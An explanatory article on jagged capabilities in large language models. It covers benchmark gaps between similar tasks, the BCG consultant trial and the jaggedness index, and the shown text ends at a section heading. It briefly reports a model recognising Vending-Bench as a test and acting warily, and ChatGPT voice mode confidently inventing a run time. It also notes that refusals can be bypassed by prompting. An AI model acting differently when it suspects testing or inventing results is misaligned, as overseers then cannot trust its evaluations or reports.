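# Jagged capabilities in large language models: uneven ability across similar tasks and its consequences for safety

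## What does it mean to call a model's abilities jagged?

An AI model's abilities are jagged when they vary across tasks in ways that people's abilities usually don't. The model may do one task as well as an expert and fail at another that looks no harder to a person. Researchers use the word mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to predict the next word in very large bodies of text, and developers then train them further to hold conversations, write code or work through mathematics.

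In a small example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and in a further answer it classified them as not rhyming.

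Explaining a rhyme scheme and writing in it are adjacent tasks, meaning that they seem to people to need nearly the same knowledge or skill. Mancoridis and colleagues found similar failures when they tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. They did better at judging whether a given example was genuine, with errors on a little over a quarter of the questions, though guessing would produce errors on only half. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so these rates describe models of that period.

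### The comparison with people

The rhyme failure looks strange only because we are used to the way people make mistakes. A teacher who infers from a short exam that a student understands a subject is usually right, because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

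Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a definition. An interpretation, *f*, is any way of sorting valid from invalid uses of a concept, and *f\** is the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on all of them is *f\**. A person who answers them all correctly therefore understands the concept. A language model might not, because its errors need not be the ones people make. Its answers may match *f\** on every keystone question and differ from it elsewhere, which the paper calls potemkin understanding, after the false village fronts of the Russian story. So an exam written for people tests a model's understanding only if models make the same kinds of errors as people.

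*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". Nobody is equally good at everything, so the paper compares a model with a group of people, either a representative sample of adults or, for areas such as computer security, a sample of experts. A model counts as smooth, rather than jagged, if its strengths and weaknesses fall where the group's do. It also counts as smooth if it is better than the group by the same amount at every task, or worse by the same amount.

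Seeing this unevenness requires a capability profile, which shows a model's scores across a set of tasks or skills side by side instead of averaging them. Morris and colleagues give the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On a competition mathematics test, it scored at about the level of the top 3% of the human experts used for comparison. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, its score corresponded to roughly the bottom 16% of people. The two results average to half a standard deviation above the human mean, which doesn't describe the model's performance on either test. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, so a profile holds for one model at one date. Morris and colleagues also condense a profile into a single number, the jaggedness index.

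Gaps between similar tasks matter more than gaps between dissimilar ones, such as competition mathematics and visual puzzles, because people infer ability at one similar task from ability at another without noticing that they are doing so. A gap between dissimilar tasks might not concern a reader, since pocket calculators surpassed people at long division decades ago without causing alarm.

### Where the term came from

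Researchers noticed uneven ability in machines before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what later writers call Moravec's paradox. As Morris and colleagues summarize it, machines could surpass people at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. Moravec was contrasting two broad kinds of ability, but by 2020 a similar unevenness had appeared within text alone. GPT-3, an early large language model, could handle complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

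The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They imagined a boundary around the tasks AI can do. The boundary is jagged because some tasks lie inside it while others that seem about as difficult lie outside, so a worker cannot judge whether AI can do a task by how hard the task seems.

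Ten months later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post of 25 July 2024. He used it to describe the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but also fail at very easy ones. One model gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and another counted only two letters "r" in "barrier". Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped. By contrast, he wrote, much of people's knowledge and problem-solving ability is highly correlated and improves together from birth to adulthood.

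The Indian Express credits Karpathy with coining the term, but O'Toole (2026) concludes that the Harvard paper probably inspired him. In *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole traced the exchange that followed Karpathy's post. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the Harvard paper, replied within three minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before.

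The term has since moved into journalism and policy. The Indian Express contrasts the success of Google and OpenAI systems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where they solved five of six problems, with chatbots' answers to a question from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. When he said he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, several chatbots told him to walk. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), the press release for that report, also describes performance as "jagged", with failures at some seemingly simple tasks.

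Researchers agree on the word "jagged" but disagree about how deep the problem goes. Karpathy thought the gaps were not fundamental and expected more work at every stage of building a model to fix them. He considered the largest missing piece to be "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and does not know. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more pessimistic. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes him as saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is "very fundamental". An intermediate possibility is that the gaps depend on how models are trained. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* links models' greater ability in coding and mathematics to verifiable rewards, which are training signals from an automatic check, such as a test that code passes or fails.

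### An experiment with consultants

The 2023 paper that supplied the metaphor reported a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The journal *Organization Science* published the peer-reviewed version in March 2026. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, describes the design and gives the published figures. The researchers first measured how well each consultant performed unaided. They then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a brief overview of how to write prompts.

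The two kinds of assignment were both close to the consultants' daily work. One was about a new product and how to bring it to market, and required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case with a correct answer, which consultants could reach only by reconciling figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

On the product assignment, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked roughly 25% faster, and human graders rated their work about 32% higher in quality. (The 40% average gain that the lead author gave in VentureBeat's *Enterprise workers gain 40 percent performance boost from GPT-4, Harvard study finds* comes from the 2023 working paper.) Consultants in the lower half of the unaided ranking improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the upper half.

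The brand strategy case went the other way:

| Group | Correct answers on the brand strategy case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and a prompting overview | 60% |

GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the less obvious point in the interviews. According to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, consultants tended to trust its analysis and so reach the wrong conclusion. The group given an overview of prompting did worst, so a little instruction in using the tool did not teach people when to distrust it.

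Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and without one. Here uplift was strongly positive on one assignment and negative on the other, with the same model and with consultants from the same firm. That is good evidence that the boundary exists and that experienced professionals can fail to see it. It is weaker evidence about how often such boundaries occur, because the trial tested only one task outside the boundary. The trial also measured people working with a model, so the losses reflect both GPT-4's error and the consultants' readiness to accept it. The brand strategy result doesn't show what current systems can do, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and several generations of models have since overtaken it.

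### What a low score can mean

To call a model's abilities jagged is to make a claim about what it can do, but the evidence for that claim is test scores. A high score on a sound test is strong evidence of ability, but a low score is ambiguous. For example, if a tester asks a model for a program that breaks into a practice server and gets nothing that works, that result alone doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

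The model may lack the ability, in which case no rewording of the request, extra tool or number of further attempts would produce a working program.

A model may also fail a test because the test did not bring out an ability it has. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or training to get a model's best performance. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A model that has to write a program in one attempt, without running it, faces a different test from one that can run the program, read the error message and try again. Morris and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's jaggedness from that of the system around it, and they note that calculators, search engines and code generators could substantially change the results of both people and models. They add that users who prompt poorly may never see a model's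 benchmark performance.

A model may also fail a task because it refused to do it. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, although The Yale Review notes that users can often get around the refusals with suitably worded prompts. A grader that checks only for a working program records a refusal as a failure, so a table of results doesn't distinguish refusal from inability.

Testers can narrow down why a model failed by reading the transcripts for refusals, repeating the test with a better harness, or using a version of the model without the refusal training. Even then, a hundred failures show only that these prompts and tools did not produce a working program, while a single success shows that the model can write one under those conditions. This difference can change how a result is interpreted in security research, where a model may refuse to write a harmful program but readily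 identify one. Its scores will show a gap between adjacent tasks, but the gap may reveal nothing about its skill at either.

### Terms from computer security

Malware is software written to do harm, such as by stealing passwords or locking a company's files until it pays. Much of it gets onto a machine through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make ordinary software do something it shouldn't. For example, a login page might let a visitor into any account if they enter a certain string of characters in the password field. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of the vulnerability, in this case the string and the steps for sending it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Before anyone writes a patch, someone has to triage the reported flaws, which means separating the real ones from the false ones and ranking the real ones by severity.

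Writing an exploit and writing a patch look like similar tasks to a person, because both depend on understanding how a program works and how it can fail. But an exploit only has to work once, while a patch has to fix the vulnerability without breaking anything else in the program.

A detector can miss bad items or flag harmless ones, so measuring it takes two figures. Sensitivity is the share of bad items it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items it leaves alone. Neither is enough by itself, since a program would have perfect sensitivity if it flagged every file and perfect specificity if it flagged none.

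To judge how far to trust an alarm, a user needs to know the detector's sensitivity, its specificity, and the base rate, which is the share of bad items among all the items it examines. Suppose a hypothetical detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 10,000 files, half of them malware. It flags 4,750 bad files and 250 harmless ones, so 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of the files are malware, which is closer to ordinary use, it catches 95 of the 100 bad files but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about ten, and about nine alarms in ten would then be correct.

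## Which gaps between similar tasks are well documented, and do they last?

In February 2026, a question similar to the repair-shop one spread across social media. It asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Answering correctly requires no expertise, only noticing that the car has to be at the car wash.

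In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the car wash question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On a single run, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Answers vary from run to run, so Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, while 33 never did and the other 15 were inconsistent. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly chose driving on the single run but chose walking on all ten repeats. It argued every time that walking burns calories and growing food pollutes, even when it chose walking.

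People did worse than the online jokes implied. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose driving, about the same rate as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. But three in ten people making a mistake is different from one model giving the wrong answer ten times in a row.

### Other explanations for the car-wash failures

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* disputes the usual reading of these failures. According to R&D World's summary, it argues that the episode reflects ambiguity about what the user wants as much as reasoning ability. Someone might read the question as a riddle or assume that the car is already there. Some of the models' reasons don't fit this explanation well. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, though the car was at home. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, describes an April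 2026 run in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and ended at "walk".

The answer depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six prompts. The model never chose driving when given only the question. When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it chose driving 85% of the time. Adding details about the user and the car raised that to 95%, and only the prompt that combined every element Jo tested reached 100%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same four-step instruction on its own produced 20 correct answers out of 20 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it produced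 no correct answers with one and six with the other.

So Sonnet could connect the car to the car wash, but often didn't. Its score of zero was therefore more a failure of elicitation than a lack of knowledge. However, both studies used only a question whose right answer is "drive", so a prompt that pushed a model towards driving on every errand would also appear to fix the problem.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this by changing the errand. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk, so a model that still answers "drive" is favouring driving whether or not the car needs to be there. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes a hidden requirement and reverses the sensible answer. Human raters confirmed the answers before any model was tested.

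Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be how often a model picks the required option when the requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> how often it picks that same option after the edit removes the requirement. Selectivity is the difference, *S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always picks that option scores 0.

| | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
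| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

GPT-5.4 would score 92% on an ordinary test, but it got only 69% of the edited questions right, so its average over both versions is about 81%. All ten models in the experiment applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so an ordinary test overstates how well they all do. The human figures are also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which questions were kept.

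The original failure persisted in a narrower form. Across the ten models, in versions from July 2026, accuracy was 73% when the hidden requirement was that an object had to be at the destination, and GPT-5.4 got only 47% of these questions right. Accuracy was 92% or more for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving, the correct answer, only 46% of the time on average.

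Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model that understood that the car was needed would favour driving at every distance. But the models' preference for walking faded with distance along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. The need for the car shifted the whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and six of the seven models began to favour driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. In Wunderlich's test, the same model chose driving in one of ten runs, so the result for even a single model and question can depend on how the tester determines the model's answer.

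An earlier version of the paper, quoted in R&D World, found that distance outweighed the purpose of the trip by a factor of 8.7 to 38. The revised version no longer relies on that ratio, which came from replacing words in the question. A different choice of replacement words gives a range of 1.2 to 19.

### Reading a clock

ClockBench tests whether models can read pictures of analogue clocks. A model has to decide whether a clock shows a possible time and, if so, report the hours, minutes and anything else on the face, such as the date. The Decoder reported that when the benchmark appeared, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL led a later leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* with 39.4%.

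The top score for reading analogue clocks had reached 50.1% in Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), compared with 90.1% for people. The survey's web page, *Technical Performance*, gives the top score as 50.6%. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies GPT-5.4 as the leading model and Claude Opus 4.6 as the lowest-ranked, and Halfbuilt (2026) puts Claude's score at 8.9%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so the 50% figure applies to spring 2026.

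People read nine in ten clocks correctly under the same rules, so ambiguity can't explain much of this gap. More reasoning didn't help either. On the older leaderboard, the version of Qwen 3-VL that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%, compared with 39.4% for the plain version, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

Stanford HAI compares the clock result with the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the two results come from different models and dissimilar tasks. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, by synthsentience, offers a closer comparison. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels around the dial, but their accuracy collapsed when the tip stopped short. This makes the short hour hand harder for them to read than the long minute hand on the same clock, a difference few people would notice.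 The same weakness would probably affect how they read pressure gauges and speedometers.

### Arithmetic with an irrelevant detail

An older gap appears in school arithmetic. Researchers at Apple took word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, and added details that didn't affect the answer. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals. In the example in computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's Yale Review essay, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190.

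Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, call this kind of pattern "ability inversion": strength on advanced tasks with unreliability on elementary ones. The Apple result is good evidence of it, because the altered and original problems require the same sums. Flawed questions in GSM8K would not explain the drop, since both versions inherit them. (Stanford HAI reports that 42% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, but the label on its chart, "Precision@50", suggests that the figure is the share of 50 suspicious questions that proved to be invalid.)

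The Apple study dates from 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. Li and colleagues provide a rough check on newer models. They added an irrelevant clause to their questions, such as the colour of the couch's cover, and selectivity barely changed in any of the ten models. The questions were about everyday choices rather than arithmetic, so the result doesn't prove that the kiwi problem has been fixed, but it is evidence against a general tendency for irrelevant details to mislead 2026 models.

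### Harder pairs, and the problem of difficulty

By late 2026 the starkest contrasts were between kinds of expert work. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. Yet in a separate Epoch run with a fixed budget, Astra solved only 2 of 68 Erdős problems, questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that no one had yet answered.

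Differences in difficulty probably explain most of this gap, even though both tests are research mathematics. The author of a FrontierMath problem already knows the answer, whereas every mathematician who had tried the 68 Erdős problems had failed to solve them, and some may be beyond any present method. People would also do far better on FrontierMath than on the Erdős problems, so a model with the same pattern is not jagged by Morris and colleagues' definition. The budget was also fixed, and a longer run might have solved more problems. To show jaggedness in mathematics, a tester would need two sets of problems that mathematicians find equally hard.

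R&D World reports two contrasting results from the AI Index. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top model scored 93%, compared with 81.2% for human experts. On PaperArena, which tests research work rather than isolated questions, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates. Difficulty alone can't explain why models beat the experts on one test and fell far behind them on the other. R&D World also reports that leading models outperform the average human chemist on ChemBench, a chemistry test, but score below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers. Those two tasks differ in both scientific field and kind of work, and the comparison includes no human score for the replications. The AI Index mostly covers 2025, so newer models may have narrowed both gaps.

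In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, on research from beginning to end. They gave the agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a similar outcome, so the failure was not limited to Claude.

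Two projects are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Doctoral students often show a similar gap, learning to run experiments before they learn which ones are worth running. But it would be unusual for a person to do all the engineering independently and still produce no acceptable result.

Two business tasks show a similar gap. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, to launch a company that would need 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and proposed a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New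 Bazooka* reports that the model did poorly on Vending-Bench, where it had to run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that it paid 40% more for stock and struggled with memory. The model also recognised Vending-Bench and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. Its caution may therefore have been a response to being tested, which can't be distinguished from weak business sense by the score alone.

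### One model, two harnesses

The harness can produce a gap by itself, and the clearest case is Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to discover by acting, and people can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for Astra:

| Harness | Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
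| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own context-management features | 99.9% |

Context management controls how much of its earlier work a model can still use during a long task. If a model loses track of what earlier moves in a puzzle revealed, it has to work out the rules again. A reader who saw only the first score could conclude that a model at the top of research mathematics still falls well short on puzzles that ordinary people solve, but the second score shows no gap worth discussing. The 37-point difference reflects the surrounding software rather than progress over time, since the model and the date are the same for both scores.

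Neither number is the "true" one. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies. Someone who uses Astra through OpenAI's own software may be closer to the second condition. The choice even affects which model comes out ahead. thezvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness in November and 97.7% on the one with its provider's features. That puts it ahead of Astra on the first and slightly behind on the second. (thezvi gives Astra's second score as 98.6%, which leaves the order unchanged.)

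Missing tools can have a similar effect in ordinary products. R&D World describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped it after a few seconds. It told him he had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the voice model could not start a timer. Adding a timer would fix the measurement, but the model would still confidently invent results when it lacked some other tool.

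### Do the gaps close?

Some gaps have closed quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to a verified 92.5% in July 2026. On its successor, ARC-AGI-3, the best score was 0.5% at release in March 2026 and 79% on the standard harness eight months later. The low early scores on these two tests were therefore not proof of a permanent limit.

Benchmarks are an unrepresentative sample of gaps, though. Their designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores start low, and developers then have a public target to work towards. A high score later shows that this gap has closed, but not whether models improved on similar tasks that nobody measured. Clock reading, also a public target, improved more slowly. The car-wash question was more famous than either, yet several models still got it wrong five months after it spread. In an undated later poll, Opper's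 *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models chose walking.

Progress is also uneven from one release to the next. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 beats Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, on most tests but scores lower on ProgramBench, a programming test (85.6% versus 91.2%).

Mollick thinks the nature of the gaps has changed. In April 2025 he described the best models as superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to tell where the models worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). In November 2026 he wrote that Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He thinks the remaining gaps are in taste and judgement.

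Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was a joyless series of web pages with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable's research paper on company registration fees had a clever design but ran to 182 pages, because it answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) that Mollick also had agents build 3D worlds, and they made 328 in two days. When he told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had, they built a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

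In the literature project, Fable corrected each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it had noticed none of them itself. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, an essay from April 2026, takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that training can't instil subjective judgement and that this gap in AI's abilities shows no sign of shrinking. Those corrections fit poorly with that view, since Fable could evidently produce the better version even though it hadn't recognised that the first one was bad. Mollick is unsure whether such cases show a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

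His judgement rests on one person's use of one new model, without a systematic test, and the model's recent predecessors still made simple errors. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, from August 2026, reports that an earlier Claude Fable still couldn't count fingers. That is a single anecdote, but Li and colleagues' results from July are more than that, and they include models that were only a few months old.

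Mitchell is more concerned with whether errors can be predicted than with how simple they are. She writes that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this is not true of AI. Models perform very well until they fail, often unexpectedly, and these failures have persisted as the systems have improved. Her position is compatible with much of Mollick's, since errors can become rarer and subtler while it remains hard to predict where they will occur.

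The car-wash and clock results support her on this point. Claude Opus 4.6 chose driving in all ten of Wunderlich's runs and met every hidden requirement in Li and colleagues' experiment, yet it reportedly came last at reading clocks. GPT-5.4 came first at reading clocks but answered fewer than half of the car-wash-type questions correctly. Both tests are easy for most people, but a user could not have predicted either model's result on one from its result on the other.

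## How is unevenness measured, and how far does one score predict another?

The clock and car-wash results show that models can be uneven in different ways, but not which model is more uneven overall or whether a new model is less uneven than the one it replaced. Morris and colleagues proposed the jaggedness index (*J*) in January 2026 to make such comparisons.

### Calculating the index

Measuring unevenness starts with choosing tasks, and Morris and colleagues describe three ways to do it. A tester can use the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as memory and reasoning, which gives a manageable list of ten to twenty. However, models may have useful skills with no human counterpart, and a good score on a memory test may not mean that a model can do useful work. A tester can instead use practical skills such as coding and writing, which are easier for users to interpret,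 but the lists are long. O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, has 232 work activities, and its European equivalent has about 14,000 skills. The third option is to choose tasks by what people use models for, though usage changes over time and data on it always describe the recent past.

Test scores then need a common scale, because 13 out of 15 on a mathematics paper and 41% on a set of puzzles are not comparable. The index measures both against people:

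*z<sub>i</sub>* = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *μ<sub>i</sub>*) / *σ<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score on task *i*, *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average human score, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of their spread. A model with *z* = 1 scores one standard deviation above the human average.

Models can score so far above people on some tasks that one score would outweigh all the others. The method therefore clips each *z* to the range from −*C* to *C*, so any value outside the range counts as the nearest limit. The paper uses *C* = 3 as an example. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, only a little over one person in a thousand scores that far above average.

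The index is the standard deviation of the model's own clipped scores, where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the scores:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*)² ]

It is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed *C*. The paper applies this to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1:

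| | People: average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, so *z* = 1.99 | 14.25, so *z* = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, so *z* = −1.02 | 75%, so *z* = 0.47 |
| *J* | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores average 0.49, and each lies about 1.5 from that average, so *J* is 1.50. With only two tasks the average is always halfway between the scores, which means that *J* is always half the gap:

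*J* = |*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>| / 2

The gap for Gemini 3 Pro is 1.82, and half of that is 0.91. The index fell because the puzzle score rose by about 1.5 standard deviations while the mathematics score rose by only 0.3. Morris and colleagues present these figures as an illustration and leave measuring real models on a full set of tasks to later research.

### How the choice of tests changes the result

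In the example, the models are compared with the contest's own entrants on AIME, whom the paper treats as experts, but with a general sample of people on ARC-AGI-1. If the mathematics comparison also used ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3. *J* would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, with no change in either model.

*J* also depends on the highest possible mark on each test. Full marks give *z* = 2.50 on AIME and *z* = 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with full marks on both would have a *J* of 0.47 and count as slightly jagged. Gemini 3 Pro is already close to full marks in mathematics, and further progress there could raise its *J* by only about 0.1. *J* may therefore fall because a test lacks harder questions, even if the model's abilities are still very uneven.

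Clipping can hide gaps in the same way. A model that is 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 30 above them on another scores 3 on both, so its *J* is 0. The paper calls the limit "somewhat arbitrary" and suggests a median-based measure as an alternative.

The number of tests of each kind also affects *J*. Suppose a share *p* of the tests give one score and the rest give another, with a gap *g* between them. Then *J* = *g*√[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is largest when the two groups are the same size. If a tester gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten mathematics tests instead of one, and it scored 1.99 on all of them, its *J* would fall from 1.50 to 0.87. The model would be just as bad at the puzzles, but *J* would fall because they made up a smaller share of the tests.

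Measured unevenness also depends on how finely a profile divides a subject, because a single score for mathematics can hide large differences between topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a mathematics benchmark in which topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%, while the overall score was 54%.

One method divides benchmarks much more finely by using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of labelled concepts. For each concept, the method averages the model's results over all the questions, giving more weight to questions that activate the concept strongly. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, has more than 45,000 concepts. Of these, 314 did not appear anywhere in a suite of ten benchmarks, so a profile built from those benchmarks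 could not reveal a weakness in them. The missing concepts included legal concepts and ones about the assistant's own instructions.

Scores on such narrow concepts can be misleading. An automatic judge rated only 4.9% to 34.5% of the Llama concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark, so a low score on a concept may come from something else in the same questions.

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, divide mathematics into 28 skills. They analyzed the answers of 2,765 models to 903 hard competition problems, which the benchmark sorts into seven types, and derived the skills by grouping problems with similar text. Their statistical model treats each skill as either mastered or not. A language model should solve a problem if it has mastered every skill the problem needs, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses.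 With 28 skills, there are about 268 million possible combinations of mastered and unmastered skills, compared with 128 for seven.

Finer division can also produce gaps by chance. If the 903 problems were split evenly into seven groups, each would have 129, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would typically score within about 4 points of that rate on each group. With 28 groups of about 32 problems, the typical error doubles to about 9 points. The model's scores would then look more uneven even if it were equally good at everything, so a tester needs to subtract the variation expected from chance before calling a fine-grained profile jagged.

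The most serious limitation for adjacent tasks is that *J* doesn't depend on how similar the tasks are. Consider two hypothetical models with these scores relative to people:

| | Writing exploits | Writing patches | Reading clocks | Reading pressure gauges | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Model Q | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |

Model P is good at both security tasks and bad at reading both kinds of dial, so a user who tried one task of each kind could predict how it would do on the other. The same user would predict wrongly both times with Model Q. Averaging the gap within each pair separates the models, giving 0 for Model P and 3 for Model Q, but someone first has to decide which tasks belong together. Morris and colleagues propose watching *J* for early signs of safety problems, and publishing the full profile alongside the index would help with that.

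### Why models' scores still rise together

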